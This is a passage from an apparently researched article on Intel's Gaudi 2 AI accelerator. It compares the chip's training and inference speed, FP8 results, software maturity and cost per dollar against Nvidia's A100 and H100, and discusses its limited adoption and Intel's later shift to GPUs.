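| In one separate process | 747.4 | 580.1 | 339.7 |
| In two separate processes | 768.7 | 602.1 | 345.4 |
| In two separate processes, with decoding on the chip | 847.7 | – | – |

The headline figures, 2.5 times the A100's speed and 1.4 times the H100's, come from comparing the bottom row for Gaudi 2 with the row above it for Nvidia. Decoding on the chip made Gaudi 2 only 10 percent faster, and without it Gaudi 2 was still 2.2 times as fast as the A100 and 1.3 times as fast as the H100.

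A reader commenting below the article objected that Nvidia's chips have had their own JPEG decoder since the A100, and had found no mention of nvJPEG, the software that uses it, in Hugging Face's post or code. The objection is fair, but the decoder probably accounts for little of the lead. If nvJPEG had given the H100 the same 10 percent speedup, Gaudi 2 would still have been 1.3 times as fast. The reader also argued that a small model exaggerates the importance of image loading, so the result may not apply to larger ones. The loading method did matter here, since moving image loading out of the main process made the H100s up to 79 percent faster and Gaudi 2 only 28 percent faster.

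### Running language models

Databricks also compared the chips at inference, using Llama 2 70B on eight chips of each kind. The Nvidia chips ran TensorRT-LLM, the version of TensorRT for language models. Gaudi 2 and the H100 were within 8 percent of each other in decode under most loads. The H100 was faster in prefill, taking 1.62 seconds for 64 users compared with 2.45 seconds for Gaudi 2.

The prefill gap is expected, because the H100 does arithmetic faster. The tie in decode is more surprising, because the H100 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth, but Venigalla and Khudia found that Gaudi 2 used a larger share of its own. However, they ran both chips in BF16 rather than FP8, and TensorRT-LLM was still new. In MLPerf's March 2024 inference round, the H100 had a large lead.

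Gaudi 2's advantage over the A100 at this kind of work is better established. Stability AI measured 673 tokens a second per Gaudi 2 chip on its 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 525 per A100 running TensorRT-LLM. A 2025 comparison by Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Korean university KAIST, also used TensorRT-LLM on the A100. With Llama 3.1 8B, one Gaudi 2 was on average 1.47 times as fast as one A100. With the 70B version, Gaudi 2 was 1.29 times as fast on two chips and 1.35 times as fast on eight. The lead was larger on eight because a Gaudi 2 server can use all its internal links only when all eight chips take part. The prompts were only 100 tokens long and the answers at most 400, which probably helped Gaudi 2, because softmax takes little time on short texts.

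Gaudi 2 also drew less power than its 600-watt rating suggests. In the KAIST tests, it used 9 percent less power than the A100 on the small model and about 21 percent less on the large one, although the A100 is rated at only 400 watts. It did 64 percent more work for the same energy on the small model. Lee and colleagues suspect that the chip switches off parts of its matrix engines when matrices are small. Gaudi 2 had no such efficiency advantage over the H100. In Kim and colleagues' FP8 matrix multiplication tests, Gaudi 2 drew at most 490 watts and the H100 about 690, but the H100 also did more work. At 4,096 by 4,096, the two were nearly equal, at 1.8 and 1.7 TFLOPS per watt.

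Gaudi 2's speed advantage over the A100 disappeared in a more realistic test at KAIST, which used requests of varying length. The team used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models. vLLM stores each conversation's keys and values in small blocks of memory and adds blocks as the conversation grows. Intel's version for Gaudi kept the addresses of these blocks in a rectangular table with one row per conversation. It filled the shorter rows with zeros, and the chip fetched an unneeded block for every zero. Intel's version also collected all the blocks before starting the attention calculation, so the matrix engines and TPCs could not work at the same time.

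As a result, the attention routine ran at about 6 percent of the A100's speed. An optimized version replaced the table with a simple list of the blocks needed. This made attention 7.4 times faster on average when the table had no zeros, and up to 56 times faster when it had many. Attention still ran at 45 percent of the A100's speed, but Gaudi 2's matrix engines are faster, so the model as a whole ran at 101 percent of the A100's speed.

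Memory management was also a problem at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024) tested models of about 7 billion weights in 16-bit formats. Gaudi 2 was faster than the A100 but ran out of memory in several tests with batches of 32 and 64. Argonne's A100s had 40 GB of memory, less than half as much as Gaudi 2, so the cause was more likely the software than the chip's capacity. The team ran Gaudi 2 without special optimization settings.

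### How much FP8 helped

FP8 can make Gaudi 2 much faster on large models. According to a March 2025 study by Lee and colleagues at NAVER and Habana, Gaudi 2 often exceeds 90 percent of its peak speed in FP8. This claim is narrower than it sounds, and seven of the study's twelve authors worked for Intel.

The 90 percent figure applies to large matrix multiplications on their own. In the prefill phase of Llama 3.1 70B, one chip reached 78 percent of peak with a 2,048-token prompt and 45 percent with 16,384 tokens. The attention calculation did not use FP8, and it takes a larger share of the time as prompts get longer. Even so, the chip sustained 514 TFLOPS at 8,192 tokens, more than its theoretical maximum in BF16. In decode, it reached 387 TFLOPS, or about 2,800 tokens a second, with 128 users and short texts.

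With suitable scaling factors, every model stayed within half a percent of its BF16 score on tests of common-sense reasoning, in line with the study's claim of an accuracy loss below 1 percent. The claim fails for small models on MMLU, where Mistral 7B lost about 4 percent. When the team left all the scaling factors at 1, Mistral 7B's common-sense score fell by 45 percent, while the Llama models lost about 1 percent at most.

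FP8 can slow Gaudi 2 down on small models. Nanda and colleagues tested TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, on Voyager, an AI supercomputer in San Diego. On a standard text, Gaudi 2 processed 32,397 tokens a second in a 32-bit format but only 23,484 with a mixture of FP8 and BF16. The model took up less than half as much memory with the mixture, but converting numbers between formats may have taken more time than the faster multiplication saved. The A100 also slowed down, from 17,024 tokens a second to 13,547, when the team used 8-bit integers.

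### Unmodified research code

The tests described so far mostly involved popular models for which Intel had prepared software. Researchers at Mila, a large AI institute in Quebec, wanted to know how chips would run the code their colleagues write. Delaunay, Bouthillier and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing Milabench*, chose 26 main tests after reviewing 867 of the institute's papers. They changed the code as little as possible and avoided versions that chip makers had optimized. Intel gave them remote access to Gaudi 2.

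Gaudi 2 was faster than the A100 on four tests and slower on eleven, and it produced no result on the other eleven. It did best on ResNet-50, at 3.2 times the A100's speed, and on training all the weights of a Llama model within one server, at 2.15 times. It was slowest on V-JEPA, a video model, at a quarter to a third of the A100's speed. The tests without results included Stable Diffusion 2 and all three on graphs, which can represent structures such as molecules. Much graph software relies on custom routines written for Nvidia's CUDA, and Gaudi 2's software could not compile them. Three of the tests without results needed two servers, so the test system may explain some of the gaps.

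Milabench gave Gaudi 2 an overall score of 0.02, where the A100 scores 1. The score is a kind of average that multiplies results together, so tests without a result pull it down sharply, and 0.02 does not mean that the chip was fifty times slower. AMD's MI300X, which failed only one test, scored 0.74 even though it too was slower than the A100 on most tests.

In plain BF16 matrix multiplication, Milabench measured 422 TFLOPS on Gaudi 2 and 293 on the A100, but Gaudi 2 ran BERT at only 0.66 times the A100's speed. The hardware cannot explain such gaps, which Delaunay and colleagues attribute mainly to the maturity of the software. They also warn that Gaudi 2 may use a faster, less precise format when a program specifies 32-bit numbers. If so, the 32-bit TinyLlama test, in which Gaudi 2 was 1.9 times as fast as the A100, is not a fair comparison.

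Recommendation models, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, look up many short lists of numbers scattered across memory. Gaudi 2's hardware cannot read less than 256 bytes at a time, so if a program needs only 64, the chip wastes three quarters of the transfer. The A100 can apparently read as little as 32 bytes. Intel's lookup routine reached only 37 percent of the speed of its GPU counterpart, so Lee and colleagues at KAIST wrote their own. The new routine reached 95 percent of the A100's speed for lists of 256 bytes or more, but only 47 percent for shorter ones. Across two complete recommendation models, Gaudi 2 was about 20 percent slower than the A100.

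In the most recent tests, reported in July 2026, Nanda and colleagues compared Gaudi 2 with first-generation Gaudi and Gaudi 3. They used more than 40,000 images to train a diffusion model that sharpens images of dust in our galaxy, and Gaudi 2 was four times as fast as first-generation Gaudi. Gaudi 3 did not bring a similar gain, although it has 64 TPCs to Gaudi 2's 24. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gaudi 2 was 2.5 to just over 3 times as fast as first-generation Gaudi, and Gaudi 3 was about twice as fast as Gaudi 2. Since Gaudi 3 did well on the language model, its software may have held it back on the diffusion model, which could not run in the default mode of Gaudi's PyTorch software.

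### Which kinds of work suited Gaudi 2

The table ranks the main comparisons by Gaudi 2's speed relative to the A100.

| Work | Speed relative to A100 | Speed relative to H100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Stable Diffusion 3, 16 chips | 2.4 | 1.6 | Stability AI |
| Fine-tuning BridgeTower, same image loading | 2.2 | 1.3 | Tom's Hardware |
| Training all weights of a Llama model | 2.15 | 0.93 | Delaunay and colleagues |
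| Running Llama 3.1 8B, short fixed prompts | 1.47 | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Training MPT language models | 1.22 | 0.55 | Venigalla and Khudia |
| Serving requests of varying length with vLLM | 1.01 | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Running recommendation models | 0.8 | – | Lee and colleagues |
| Training BERT with unmodified code | 0.66 | 0.38 | Delaunay and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA | 0.32–0.41 | 0.18–0.22 | Delaunay and colleagues |

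Gaudi 2 did best on large, regular matrix multiplications, and worst on scattered memory reads and on code written for CUDA. The type of work does not fully explain the ranking, however, because LoRA fine-tuning and full training of a Llama model are near opposite ends of the table even though they involve much the same matrix multiplications.

The BERT results give a rough idea of how much Gaudi 2's performance depended on software. In MLPerf, where Habana prepared the code, Gaudi 2 was about 7 percent faster than Nvidia's A100 entry. With Mila's code, it was 34 percent slower than the A100. The 1.6-fold difference between the two comparisons is larger than Gaudi 2's 1.4-fold advantage over the A100 in peak matrix speed.

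## Was it cheaper to use, and who adopted it?

Gaudi 2 cost about a third as much as rival chips, by Intel's estimate. With data-center costs included, it was cheaper to use than the H100 only on tasks where the H100 was less than about 1.4 times as fast. This was true of some text generation but not of most training. Few organizations are known to have used Gaudi 2 on a large scale.

### The pitch and the prices

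Habana has pitched Gaudi as doing more work per dollar since the first generation. In 2021, Amazon introduced DL1 instances, which are servers with first-generation Gaudi chips that customers rent by the hour. Amazon advertised "up to 40%" better price-performance than its own Nvidia instances, measured as training work per dollar of rent. At the full 40 percent, a job that cost $100 on Nvidia's chips would cost about $71 on DL1, even if it took longer.

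That figure does not apply to Gaudi 2, which Amazon appears never to have rented out. When Databricks tested Gaudi 2, it listed Amazon's cloud as a source of first-generation Gaudi only. Customers could use Gaudi 2 in Intel's developer cloud or buy servers with the chip from Supermicro and WiWynn.

Habana Labs' *HABANA® GAUDI®2* (2022) made a bolder promise for the new chip, advertising both better price-performance and higher speed than the A100. The launch statement, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance reposted as *Intel’s Habana Labs Launches Second-Generation AI Processors for Training and Inferencing*, attributed part of the savings to the chip's built-in Ethernet ports. In June 2023, Intel forecast that Gaudi 2 would also beat the H100 on price-performance once FP8 worked. Mujtaba's *Intel Gaudi 2 Accelerators Showcase Competitive Performance Per Dollar Against NVIDIA H100* reported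 that Intel was still making the price argument in March 2024.

In June 2024, Intel (2024) gave server makers a list price of $65,000 for a kit of eight Gaudi 2 chips and the board that connects them, or $8,125 per chip. It estimated that comparable platforms cost three times as much, or about $195,000, but did not name them, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out. Intel priced the Gaudi 3 kit at $125,000, "two-thirds the cost" of its rivals. That implies a rival price of $187,500, so Intel seems to have had the same competitor in mind both times.

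TechRadar reported that Supermicro was selling a complete server with eight Gaudi 2 chips for $90,000, which was $25,000 more than the kit. If the other parts of an H100 server also cost $25,000, that server would cost $220,000. The Gaudi 2 server would then cost 41 percent as much, compared with a third for the kit alone.

### A fourfold advantage?

Before Intel published its prices, ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Shows Intel Gaudi2 is 4x Better Performance Per Dollar* used one of Nvidia's own slides to make a much stronger case for Gaudi 2. In MLPerf's Stable Diffusion test of November 2023, Nvidia's largest system was about 8 times as fast as Intel's but had 16 times as many chips. ServeTheHome assumed that an H100 cost more than twice as much as a Gaudi 2, based on its own understanding rather than a published price. On that assumption, the chips in Nvidia's system cost at least 32 times as much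 as those in Intel's.

Most of the advantage came from the difference in system size. Nvidia's large system was only 4 times as fast as its own 64-chip system, despite having 16 times as many chips. By ServeTheHome's arithmetic, the small H100 system would also have 4 times the price-performance of the large one.

In a comment on ServeTheHome's article, a reader made a fairer comparison, using 64 chips of each type. The H100 was twice as fast and, on ServeTheHome's assumption, cost twice as much, so the two were equally good value. ServeTheHome had described the result as between "relatively close" and fourfold. At Intel's later prices, Gaudi 2 would have done 1.5 times as much work as the H100 per dollar spent on chips, or 1.2 times as much per dollar spent on servers.

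Another reader noted that the H100 needs less space and infrastructure for the same work. A company that replaces one H100 server with two Gaudi 2 servers must power, cool and house both.

### The cost of running a data center

Kim and colleagues included these costs in a 2025 study of language-model inference in FP8. They assumed that a data center has a fixed amount of work to do, so that it needs more servers if each one is slower. The cost of doing the work on Gaudi 2, relative to the H100, is then

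(p × S + I) / (t × (S + I))

where S is the price of an H100 server, I is the cost of infrastructure and electricity per server, p is the Gaudi 2 server's relative price and t is its relative speed. A result below 1 means that Gaudi 2 is cheaper.

In their example, Kim and colleagues set the infrastructure cost equal to the price of the more expensive server. With the prices above, that adds $220,000 to each server, for a total of $310,000 with Gaudi 2 and $440,000 with the H100. Gaudi 2 costs 70 percent as much, so it at least breaks even if the H100 is no more than 1.4 times as fast. The table applies this threshold to four MLPerf comparisons.

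| Task | H100's speed (Gaudi 2 = 1) | Cost on Gaudi 2, servers only (H100 = 1) | Cost on Gaudi 2, with infrastructure (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests with GPT-J | 1.09 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Training GPT-3, with FP8 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 1.34 |
| Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B | 2.8 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| Gaudi 2's weakest inference result, March 2024 | 3.35 | 1.37 | 2.36 |

For GPT-3 training, Intel's 2023 forecast holds if only server prices are counted, but not if infrastructure is included. The infrastructure figure is a rough assumption and may overstate Gaudi 2's costs, because each rack can supply limited power and can hold more servers if they draw less. In the FP8 multiplication tests, Gaudi 2 drew about 30 percent less power than the H100. If infrastructure costs fell in the same proportion, Gaudi 2 would break even at 1.8 instead of 1.4, still slightly too low for GPT-3.

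Kim and colleagues compared the speed of Gaudi 2 and the H100 but did not declare either chip cheaper overall, because real prices are negotiated and usually confidential. In the prefill phase of inference, the H100 was up to twice as fast on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, but in the decode phase, Gaudi 2 matched or beat it on short texts.

Gaudi 2 had an advantage in decoding because decoding multiplies large weight matrices by thin ones, with one row per request. With 64 requests and a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, Gaudi 2 reached 253 TFLOPS in FP8 and the H100 reached 134. Switching from BF16 to FP8 also made Gaudi 2's decoding about 50 percent faster, while the H100 gained less than 25 percent. Gaudi 2's advantage shrank on long texts.

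Gaudi 2 therefore looks cheapest for services that read short prompts and write answers of moderate length. An operator could also use H100s for prefill and Gaudi 2 for decode. Gaudi 2 may also suit older data centers, many of which have racks designed for the A100's 400 watts. Kim and colleagues limited both chips to that level and found almost no loss of speed in decode. Five of the study's seven authors had also worked with Habana on the FP8 report from NAVER Cloud.

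### Standard Kernel's rewrite

The most favorable cost figure for Gaudi 2 dates from November 2026. Standard Kernel, a start-up in Palo Alto, used AI to rewrite the chip's software for Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion weights. Gaudi 2 then ran decode 60 percent faster and prefill 8 percent faster than an H100, according to *W specyficznych rozwiązaniach Intel Gaudi 2 jest bardziej efektywny niż HX100* (Wedelek, 2026).

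Gaudi 2 rented for $0.60 an hour and the H100 for $3.50, or 5.83 times as much. Multiplying 1.6 by 5.83 gives Gaudi 2 about 9.3 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 in decode. The published figure is 9.4, and rounding probably explains the difference.

Most of that advantage comes from the rent. The rewrite made decode 2.84 times as fast and prefill 3.21 times as fast, so the original software must have run decode at about 56 percent of the H100's speed and prefill at 34 percent. *Ускоритель Intel был в два-три раза медленнее Nvidia H100, а теперь быстрее* (MPAK, 2026) similarly describes Gaudi 2 as two to three times slower before the change. Even with the old software, Gaudi 2 would have produced 3.3 times as many decode tokens per dollar as the H100 at these rents.

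Gaudi 2 and the H100 differ much more in rent than in purchase price. At $0.60 per chip per hour, a Gaudi 2 server rents for $4.80 an hour, so recovering its $90,000 price takes just over two years of constant use. An H100 server rents for $28 an hour, so recovering its $220,000 price would take about 11 months. Gaudi 2's low rent therefore seems to reflect weak demand as well as lower cost, and it could rise if demand grew.

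Standard Kernel also tested a narrow case in which 16 simultaneous requests of 70,000 tokens each had 95 percent of their tokens in common. A server can process the 66,500 shared tokens once and reuse the stored keys and values, which leaves 3,500 new tokens per request. The prefill result therefore does not show how Gaudi 2 would handle a long prompt that is entirely new. The setup does resemble the growing use of AI agents, which SemiAnalysis found reuse very large parts of their prompts.

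Neither Wedelek nor MPAK describes how Standard Kernel tuned the H100, and the tuning could change which chip was faster. Standard Kernel sells AI-written chip software. According to Chowdhry's *Standard Kernel*, the company reported that its code made complete workloads on the H100 run 1.8 to 4 times as fast. If this model ran 1.8 times as fast, the H100 would be ahead in decode. Gaudi 2 would still produce about 5 times as many tokens per dollar, and more than twice as many if the H100 became 4 times as fast. Gaudi 2's cost advantage is therefore much more secure than its speed advantage, as long as rental prices don't change.

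### Who used Gaudi 2

Much of the known use was on Intel's own machines. Intel ran its largest MLPerf entry in its developer cloud. Databricks also tested the chip there and said access was restricted.

Genesis Cloud also rented out the chip. Intel advertised that Gaudi 2 servers did twice as much work per watt as A100 servers, citing a test by Supermicro, which sells both. The KAIST researchers measured an advantage of only 64 percent on a small language model.

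In September 2023, Intel announced its most ambitious Gaudi 2 project, a supercomputer with 4,000 of the chips and Stability AI as the main customer. It is unclear whether Intel completed it. The speed tests that Stability AI published six months later used at most 256 chips, and Intel's largest MLPerf entry used about 1,000.

Researchers could use Gaudi 2 on the Voyager supercomputer, though Voyager started with first-generation Gaudi chips and never accounted for a large share of Gaudi 2 sales. In 2023, Intel also made a version for China with 21 Ethernet ports instead of 24 to comply with US export rules.

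Gaudi sales were small for the industry. Intel aimed for $500 million in sales from all its Gaudi chips in 2024 and missed that target. At list price, $500 million would have bought 32,000 Gaudi 3 chips in kits. For comparison, ServeTheHome estimated that a single Nvidia supercomputer with 10,752 H100s would cost more than $400 million.

### Why sales were weak

Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, blamed the missed target on software that was hard to use and on the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3. The evidence for the software problem is strong. If Standard Kernel's results are right, Intel's software still reached only about a third of Gaudi 2's attainable speed on one model four years after launch.

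Customers had to do much of the tuning themselves or get help from Intel. Inflection AI, which moved its language models to Intel's Gaudi chips, worked with Habana's engineers to split up the attention calculation so that the matrix engines could work on one layer while the TPCs started on the next. Some problems also carried over to the next chip, Gaudi 3. Sail Research found that the step in vLLM that collects stored keys and values used less than 30 percent of that chip's memory bandwidth, and the KAIST team had found a similar bottleneck on Gaudi 2.

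Intel gave buyers a reason to wait in April 2024, when it announced that Gaudi 3 would have four times Gaudi 2's BF16 computing power and 1.5 times its memory bandwidth. A Gaudi 3 kit cost 1.9 times as much as a Gaudi 2 kit, so it offered about twice as much computing power per dollar. Gaudi 2 still offered more memory and memory bandwidth per dollar, which matter mainly for decode.

Buyers also had reason to doubt that the line would continue. In 2023, before Gaudi 3 went on sale, Gelsinger said that a chip called Falcon Shores would combine Gaudi and Intel's GPUs in 2025, according to TweakTown's *Intel Gaudi 3 AI accelerator is faster than NVIDIA's current-gen H100*. A company that rewrote its code for Gaudi 2 could expect to rewrite it again within a few years. This made the software problem worse, because tuning takes months and helps only if the company keeps using the same kind of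 chip.

A chip shortage is a less convincing explanation. ServeTheHome reported in November 2023 that Gaudi 2 was in short supply, though less so than the H100, and this may have limited early sales. But a shortage does not explain the low rental prices of 2026. IBM Cloud, whose service Intel described as the first major commercial deployment of Gaudi 3, has been offering new customers half off for six months, which also suggests that weak demand is the problem.

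### Intel's move to GPUs

By October 2026, Intel still supported Gaudi 2 and sold Gaudi 3, but its new designs were GPUs. According to *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026), Falcon Shores will remain an internal development project. Intel plans to follow it with Crescent Island, a GPU for inference, and later with Jaguar Shores.

Intel's Crescent Island chip reverses some of Gaudi 2's main design choices. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) describes a chip with 256 small matrix units in place of Gaudi 2's two large matrix engines. Its programmable cores can run special mathematical functions alongside ordinary arithmetic, which should help with the exponentials that slow Gaudi 2 down. Intel's own card has 160 GB of memory and draws 350 watts, and other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480 GB.

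Crescent Island's memory is large but slow, because Intel chose a cheaper type than HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives a peak of 1,300 TFLOPS in FP8, 1.5 times Gaudi 2's, but a memory bandwidth of 1.5 TB/s, compared with Gaudi 2's 2.45 TB/s. Reading 70 GB of weights for each token would take about 47 milliseconds, which would limit a single user to 21 tokens a second, compared with 35 on Gaudi 2.

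Intel published its first benchmarks of the new line in November 2026. Killian (2026) reported in *Intel Benchmarks Show 350W GPU D270 Beating NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000* that the Intel chip beat Nvidia's by up to 5.9 times. Killian considered the D270 especially well suited to scientific computing, so the figure may be a poor guide to its speed on language models.
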